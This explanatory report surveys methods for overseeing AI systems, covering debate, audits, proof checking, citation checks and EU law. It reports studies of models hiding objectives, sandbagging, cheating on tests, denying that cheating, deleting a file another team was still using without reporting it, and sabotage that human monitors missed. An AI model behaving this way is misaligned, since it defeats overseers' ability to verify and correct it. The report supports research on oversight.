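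Researchers have not settled whether truth has a lasting advantage in debate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argued most persuasively for answers they believed, which favors the truth only if those beliefs are true. Training may also change this advantage. The paper cites one experiment in which debaters trained against a weaker AI judge learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, and another in which training through debate reduced a model's tendency to game its rewards.

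Debate only partly meets the definition of a procedure, because the judge compares one model's statements with another's, and the AI system under oversight may have produced both. A debate with verified quotations comes closer, because it checks some of the statements against a document that neither debater controls.

### Audits with access to the model

An audit examines the model instead of a single output. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had four teams audit a model for a hidden objective. Three teams could inspect the model's internal activity and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed.

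According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data. That makes sense, because the model had learned to conceal its objective in conversation but had no control over the documents that had taught it the objective. Searching those documents is a procedure in the strict sense. The exercise can't show how much the data contributed compared with access to the model's internals, because the losing team had neither. It also involved only one model, which did have a hidden objective, so it can't show how often an audit would wrongly find a hidden objective in a model without one.

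*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a later exercise in which one team investigated ten models for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. *AuditBench* (2026) reports that prompting the models and reading their answers was not enough to identify the ones that were sandbagging. Several promising methods emerged only after the exercise, when the researchers already knew which models were sandbagging. The exercise could reveal weaknesses in the methods, but with a single team and ten models it was too small to produce a hit rate.

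*AuditBench* extends the approach to a larger collection of models with different hidden behaviours, so that researchers can compare auditing tools on the same models. Its developers trained the models to resist confessing, to varying degrees, because a model that reveals its hidden behaviour when asked is too easy a test. As in Anthropic's exercise, the developers planted each behaviour deliberately, so the results may not carry over to aims that arise by accident.

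### Splitting a task into parts

A long report is easier for an overseer to check one claim at a time. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested an automated version of this. GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine smaller ones, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. People answered the smaller questions where its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total, and the model combined all the answers into a final one.

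The team tried this on questions where the model's confidence was lowest. Compared with having people answer whole questions unaided, splitting the questions raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual questions that required a web search. It lowered accuracy by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions and made no difference on three sets of questions about deception by AI. These figures are all rough because the test contained only 122 questions across all subjects.

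In the deception task, people had to decide whether an AI system in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. The procedure failed because the model's smaller questions were about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, and none were about what the system was doing. The smaller questions need to be about the system's conduct, such as whether it sent a file to anyone the user hadn't named. An overseer who writes them before reading the system's report also has a better chance of noticing what the report leaves out.

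Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried to fix the method by making the model explain how each part related to the purpose of the check. A different problem then appeared, because on one set of questions the model had already filled in 96% of the parts and people mostly reviewed its answers. On questions that Gemini got wrong, the accuracy of groups of three raters fell from 36.2% without help to 21.8% with the split task. Their accuracy on questions that Gemini got right rose by 11.5 points, which hid the loss in the overall average.

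### Independent repetition

Having several people judge the same output usually improves accuracy. In the experiment by Jain's team, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and the majority of five or six raters 80.6%. In the experiment by Xu's team, individuals were right 43.5% of the time and the majority 49.9%. Carro and colleagues found that, after debates, groups of judges who voted without talking to each other were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident judges had more weight. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

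A second checker is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. If two checkers each get a share *e* of items wrong, and φ is the correlation between their errors (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical), then

share that both get wrong = *e*² + φ × *e* × (1 − *e*)

Shi and colleagues measured φ on eight sets of safety-related tasks, using two models and groups of three people. People and models both got a little over a third of the items wrong. With *e* set at 35%, the formula gives these results:

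| Second checker | Correlation of errors (φ) | Both wrong | First checker's errors that the second gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with unrelated errors | 0 | 12% | 65% |
| People checking a model | 0.41 | 22% | 38% |
| Another company's model | 0.60 | 26% | 26% |

Even models from different companies shared most of their errors. Human checkers were more useful as a second opinion, but only if they worked independently. People were right in 36.7% of the cases where Claude Sonnet was wrong, but in only 20.6% when they first saw three possible answers from it. An overseer who wants an independent second opinion should therefore collect the checker's answer before showing them the model's.

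Running the same model many times is cheaper and provides a different kind of information. The fact-checking model in the study by Jain's team answered each question 50 times. Where no more than 62% of its answers agreed, its verdict was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 87.7% overall. Disagreement was thus a useful warning, but more than half of the model's errors were on sentences where its answers mostly agreed. The figures imply about 236 errors on all 1,918 sentences, of which only about 111 were on the 280 sentences with weak agreement. On the deception questions in the study by Xu's team, the model's confidence gave no indication of whether it was right, however the researchers measured it.

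Copies of one model can also persuade each other to abandon correct answers. Carro's team had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate. When all seven were Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer in 16.5% of cases and corrected a wrong one in 8.6%. In panels that mixed different models, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer in 11.1% of cases and corrected a wrong one in 27.8%. Carro's team instructed the judges to hold particular beliefs, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary use.

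Disagreement between two checkers is a good reason to read the logs, but confidence is a poor way to decide which checker is right. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of data and confidence measures for choosing automatically between the human and the AI answer. On average, even the best rule for each combination did slightly worse than always using whichever source was better overall.

### Accuracy, time and coverage

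| Procedure | Comparison | Result | Time per item | Claims it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching paragraphs (Irons and colleagues) | AI explanation | About 81% of errors caught, against 40% | 33 seconds, against 25 | What a known document says |
| Quotations from the web (Jain and colleagues) | Raters' own searches | 73.3% correct, against 69.3% | About 4 minutes | Facts with a public record |
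| Debate (Rahman and colleagues) | Single adviser | 70.1% correct, against 60.0% | About 11 minutes | Questions with two fixed answers |
| AI-written research list (Recchia and colleagues) | Research without the list | 73% correct, against 74% | About 20 minutes | Specialist questions, without success |
| Split task (Xu and colleagues) | Whole question, unaided | 25 points better on long texts, no change on deception | Not reported | Questions with separable parts |
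| Audit with training data (Anthropic) | Audit by prompts alone | Three of three teams succeeded, against none of one | Days | Aims that training has left traces of |

The accuracy figures come from different tasks, so they can't be ranked against each other. The times are a better guide to which methods an organisation could use. For 1,000 outputs, comparing each with matching paragraphs would take one person about nine hours. Debates would take about 183 hours, and searches of 20 minutes each would take about 333 hours. The slower methods are therefore realistic only for a sample or for outputs that could do serious harm. Checking a random 5% of the outputs with 20-minute searches would take about 17 hours.

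Unaided reading is faster than most of these procedures, and it sometimes works. Xu's team had people read a set of conversations and decide whether the AI system in each was pursuing a hidden agenda. Individual raters judged 77.8% of the conversations correctly, and the majority verdict was correct for 83.3%, slightly more than GPT-5-mini achieved. Raters were good at recognising attempts to manipulate the user, such as those familiar from ordinary scams. They knew they were looking for suspicious behaviour, and the transcripts contained the behaviour itself, whereas most judges in laboratory studies of deception have only a speaker's account of something that happened elsewhere.

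Reading worked less well on SHADE-Arena, a collection of records in which an AI agent may have secretly done a harmful task alongside its assigned work. Groups of raters judged 42% of these records correctly in the study by Xu's team and 61% in the study by Shi's team, so neither figure is precise. People noticed warning signs familiar from everyday fraud but tended to miss sabotage within routine technical steps.

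No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned overseers of AI either to look for signs of deception or to follow a checking procedure, and then compared how many deceptive outputs each group caught. The study by Shi's team covers a similar subject, including lies and sabotage by AI, but it did not randomly assign people to conditions, and the help it tested was a model's suggestions, not outside evidence. The experiment by Irons and colleagues is closer in design. It assigned people at random and used false entries that a model had written to be believable. One group could rely only on what an AI told them, while the others could consult the source. However, participants were not told to look for signs of lying, and they knew their job was to find errors, which an overseer approving routine outputs may forget.

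## Records of AI checks in mathematics, courts and daily use

When Park and colleagues asked students how they had caught a liar, few had relied on behaviour alone. Similarly, in known cases of false output from AI systems, someone usually compared the output with information from outside it. Most of these cases involve error rather than deception, because nothing suggests that the system believed its statement was false. Nobody can count the falsehoods that went undetected, either by the students or in AI output.

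### How a proof checker works

Mathematicians have the most reliable procedure. Lean, a programming language introduced in 2013, lets a computer check a proof as follows:

1. The author writes the statement of the theorem in Lean's language, which fixes exactly what the proof must establish.
2. The author writes the proof, by hand or with software that searches for steps.
3. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps and leaves nothing implicit.
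4. A small program called the kernel compares each step with a short list of logical rules. A step may use only axioms, definitions and results that the kernel has already accepted.
5. If any step breaks a rule, the kernel rejects the proof.

To prove that two even numbers, 2*m* and 2*n*, always have an even sum, the author has to supply a number whose double is 2*m* + 2*n*. The kernel can confirm *m* + *n* from the rules of arithmetic, but the step fails if the author supplies *m* × *n*, however confident the accompanying text sounds.

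The author's honesty and skill therefore don't matter. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) quotes Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, who thinks the main reason mathematicians love Lean is that it lets them work with people they have never met. They can work with a language model that nobody has reason to trust in the same way.

An author can cheat by writing "sorry", a placeholder that makes Lean accept a gap, or by adding a convenient new axiom. Both are easy to find, because one command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), which tested a model on 100 conjectures, reports that its main theorems rest only on the three standard axioms of classical mathematics.

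The kernel can also contain mistakes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, mentions a recent soundness bug, a fault that could let a false proof through. The usual protection is an independent check, and de Moura (2026) points out in *Lean* that users can export a proof to run one.

### OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

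None of the three had Lean code, as Xena notes. This was a mistake, not a deception. OpenAI's release notes had warned that some results without formal proofs might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

The withdrawals are weak evidence that Lean works. All three came from one error, and since 55% of the manuscripts had no code, a single error would more likely than not have been in a manuscript without code by chance. Lean's kernel is a better reason for confidence, because it would have rejected a step with the wrong sign.

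A paper can also come with Lean code that does not check its main result. Xena counts about 290 theorems in the release with Lean code, and for around 38 of them (13%) the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which is impressive but is not the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said that the company was sharing formal versions of many of the proofs and would add more. But a reader who saw only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily be misled into thinking its main result had been checked, even though no one had lied.

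### Does the formal statement say what it should?

A proof assistant's kernel confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement. Someone still has to decide whether that statement means the same as the theorem in the paper.

Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, stating that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so the statement is false when *a*, *b* and *c* are all zero. This slip would do little harm, because nobody could prove the statement. Slips that make a statement easier to prove are dangerous because, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains, nothing visibly fails and the result is a true theorem, but not the intended one.

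An expert can spot an error in a two-line statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, because a wrong definition of one group would probably have made the list wrong and so impossible to prove complete. This is a good argument for a theorem this rigid, but not for one that a weaker definition would make easier to prove.

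Language models can help compare informal statements with their formal versions. For *LeanReviewBench*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 197 pairs of such statements from 18 Lean projects and asked models whether each pair matched. One of their motivating examples comes from OpenAI's release, where a manuscript requires a two-dimensional object but the Lean version drops the requirement, and the Lean version's documentation acknowledges this.

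The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right 82.7% of the time. Its published scores imply that it caught 92 of the 110 mismatches and wrongly flagged 16 of the 87 faithful translations. People are far worse at spotting lies, but more than half of the items in this collection were mismatches. If only 13% of statements were wrong, about 40% of the model's flags would be correct at the same error rates. Another OpenAI model drafted the answer key, and a person reviewed only the cases it found uncertain, so the two models may share mistakes that the score doesn't reflect.

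In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) prove that faithfully translating ordinary mathematical language into formal language is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. They argue that a Lean check may therefore offer no confidence in the written proof. Their main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. They show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one.

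This matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written argument or reuse its steps. It doesn't undermine the theorem if the formal statement is correct, because the Lean proof is itself a proof. The impossibility result only rules out a method that works for every text, so a mathematician can still read a particular statement and find it correct.

### What the Yang–Mills committee had to check

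Five physicists who reviewed another OpenAI result give the clearest account of this division of labour. OpenAI had proved that the quantum version of Yang–Mills theory, which is the basis of the modern understanding of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object.

On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in their statement *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and the problem statement matched those standard in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version matched the informal one. Three weeks later, Douglas and colleagues reported that these checks had been the hard part. They wrote that a computer settles whether the proof is valid, but not "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

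The formal theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the object it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee then wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the weak test to mislead anyone, but the episode shows why whoever makes a claim shouldn't be the only one to decide what would confirm it.

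Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on. No proof checker could have caught this, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who had the idea. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) had already reported similar concerns from critics in August, as part of a dispute over academic standards. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians.

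A proof's novelty also needs a separate check. In 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he knew of no solution, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*. The model had found solutions in existing papers. Lean would have accepted those proofs, and correcting the claim took someone who knew the literature.

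### Invented citations

Lawyers can check AI output more simply, by looking up the cases it cites. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings that contain material invented by AI. It listed more than 500 decisions by November 2025 and passed 1,000 during 2026. The database includes only cases in which a court dealt with the problem, so its count is a lower limit on how often the problem occurs.

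In the best-documented cases, an opposing lawyer or a judge discovered the false citations by trying to find the sources. In one case from May 2025, the reader's impression was little help. Michael Wilner, a retired judge overseeing part of an insurance dispute in California, found a brief's authorities persuasive and looked them up to learn more. At least two did not exist, and about nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way. He ordered the law firms to pay about $31,000.

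Large firms with checking rules have made the same mistake. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York firm, apologised to a bankruptcy judge after the opposing firm found AI errors in one of its filings. Sullivan & Cromwell had policies that should have caught the errors, but its lawyers had not followed them. A procedure that people can skip under pressure gives less protection than one they can't skip, such as software that blocks a filing until it has matched each citation to a legal database.

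In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government that contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. Later that year The Independent, a news outlet in Newfoundland and Labrador, found false citations in a health report for which the province had paid Deloitte about C$1.6 million. Some credited real researchers with papers that did not exist, so the outlet could check by asking one of them.

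Rudge's discovery began with suspicion, but, as with some of the lies in the diary study, the suspicion came from knowledge of the subject, not from the style of the writing.

The false citations in these court filings were almost certainly errors. A language model can produce a plausible citation without aiming to mislead, and most of the lawyers seem to have believed what they filed. In 2023, in an early instance, a New York lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a case it had given him was real, and it said yes.

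Looking up a citation shows only that the case exists, so somebody still has to read it to see whether it supports the argument.

### Models that cheat on tests

Procedures fail when a system can pass the check without doing the work. This practical form of Goodhart's law is common among AI agents. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%.

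*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Anyone who checked only the free space would have judged the task a success.

Models differ so widely that the choice of model clearly matters. But a low score on 25 scenarios doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere, and security tasks seem to produce more cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises, in which a model proves success by producing a hidden string of text, and had each of the 1,518 run records audited. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution or reading the answer from the testing system's own files.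 Discounting those passes cut the average success rate from 41.5% to 26.1%.

Earlier audits of similar exercises had found far less cheating. One by the American standards agency NIST found it in 0.3% of logs, and another found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The audits covered different models and counted different things, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The pass rate alone would not have revealed the cheating.

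Explicitly prohibiting cheating and warning that it meant automatic failure reduced Kouremetis's measure of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and the cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test system itself. Four models cheated more under stricter instructions, but this may be chance, since each had only 23 runs per instruction.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on security tasks and found that all of them had cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Using a shortcut isn't in itself a lie, but denying it is closer to one. The run records were a better source than the models' own accounts.

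One reply is to keep the test out of the model's reach. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, even by accident. In programming, there is direct evidence that hiding tests reduces cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered programming tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set. When the model could not see the tests, cheating fell to nearly zero. Hiding tests has a drawback, because honest programmers also use them to find their mistakes.

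Another reply is to audit a random sample of passing runs. At the rate of cheating Kouremetis found, an auditor who read ten runs would have a 99% chance of finding at least one case. At a rate of 0.8%, the auditor would have to read about 370 runs for a 95% chance.

### Approving requests by habit

Many AI agents ask a person's permission before they edit a file or run a command. This safeguard depends on the person reading each request. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Claude Code auto mode* that users of its programming agent approve 93% of these requests.

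A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. If nearly all the requests are harmless, a careful person will also approve nearly all of them. To measure how often people approve out of habit, a company would have to insert some harmful requests and count how many of them get approved. Truth-default theory would still predict that people give such routine requests little scrutiny.

Experienced users often stop approving requests one at a time. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent approve its own actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with about 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have moved from approving each action to watching for problems, which could be an improvement or just easier.

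The usual remedy is to ask permission less often and only for actions that matter. Anthropic did this by confining its agent to a sandbox, an area of the computer where it can work freely but can't reach other files or unapproved websites. In the company's own use, this cut permission requests by 84%. The sandbox is a procedure, since its limits hold whatever reasons the agent gives. Having fewer requests is also supposed to make people judge the remaining ones more carefully, but Anthropic has not shown that it does.

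Software can also screen approval requests. In auto mode, a second model blocks actions that seem to exceed what the user asked for. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. It is probably safer than switching off approvals, but less safe than having a person read each request carefully.

### What European law asks of overseers

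The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit, education and policing. Article 14 requires companies to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Its main demands differ in how much they rely on somebody noticing a problem:

| What Article 14 provides for | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Overseers understand the system's limits and can detect anomalies | Vigilance |
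| Overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | Vigilance |
| Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Judgement, helped by suitable tools |
| Overseers can ignore or reverse an output, or stop the system | Someone first noticing a reason to |
| Two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on remote biometric identification, such as face recognition | A fixed check |

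The two-person rule comes closest to a procedure, because it applies no matter how convincing the match looks. It covers only one kind of system, and the law allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control. Two people looking at the same pair of faces may also make the same mistake.

Article 14 was originally due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

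The most influential criticism of such rules predates the Act. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies from around the world and found that people mostly cannot do what the policies require, such as recognising which of an algorithm's recommendations are wrong. He also argued that the rules do harm, because having an overseer makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets its vendor and the agency using it blame the overseer.

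Green would move the burden of proof to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the decision. Being aware of automation bias is not evidence of having overcome it, so Article 14's warning about the bias would not meet that standard.

His evidence comes mostly from older systems that give officials a score or recommendation, but the findings on people who check language models are similar. The power to override or stop a system is still useful even if overseers notice little themselves, because an audit or a log may reveal the problem and somebody must then be able to act. Article 14 also allows better methods, since it lets companies build oversight measures into the system. These could include comparing the system's reports with independent records before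 a person approves them.
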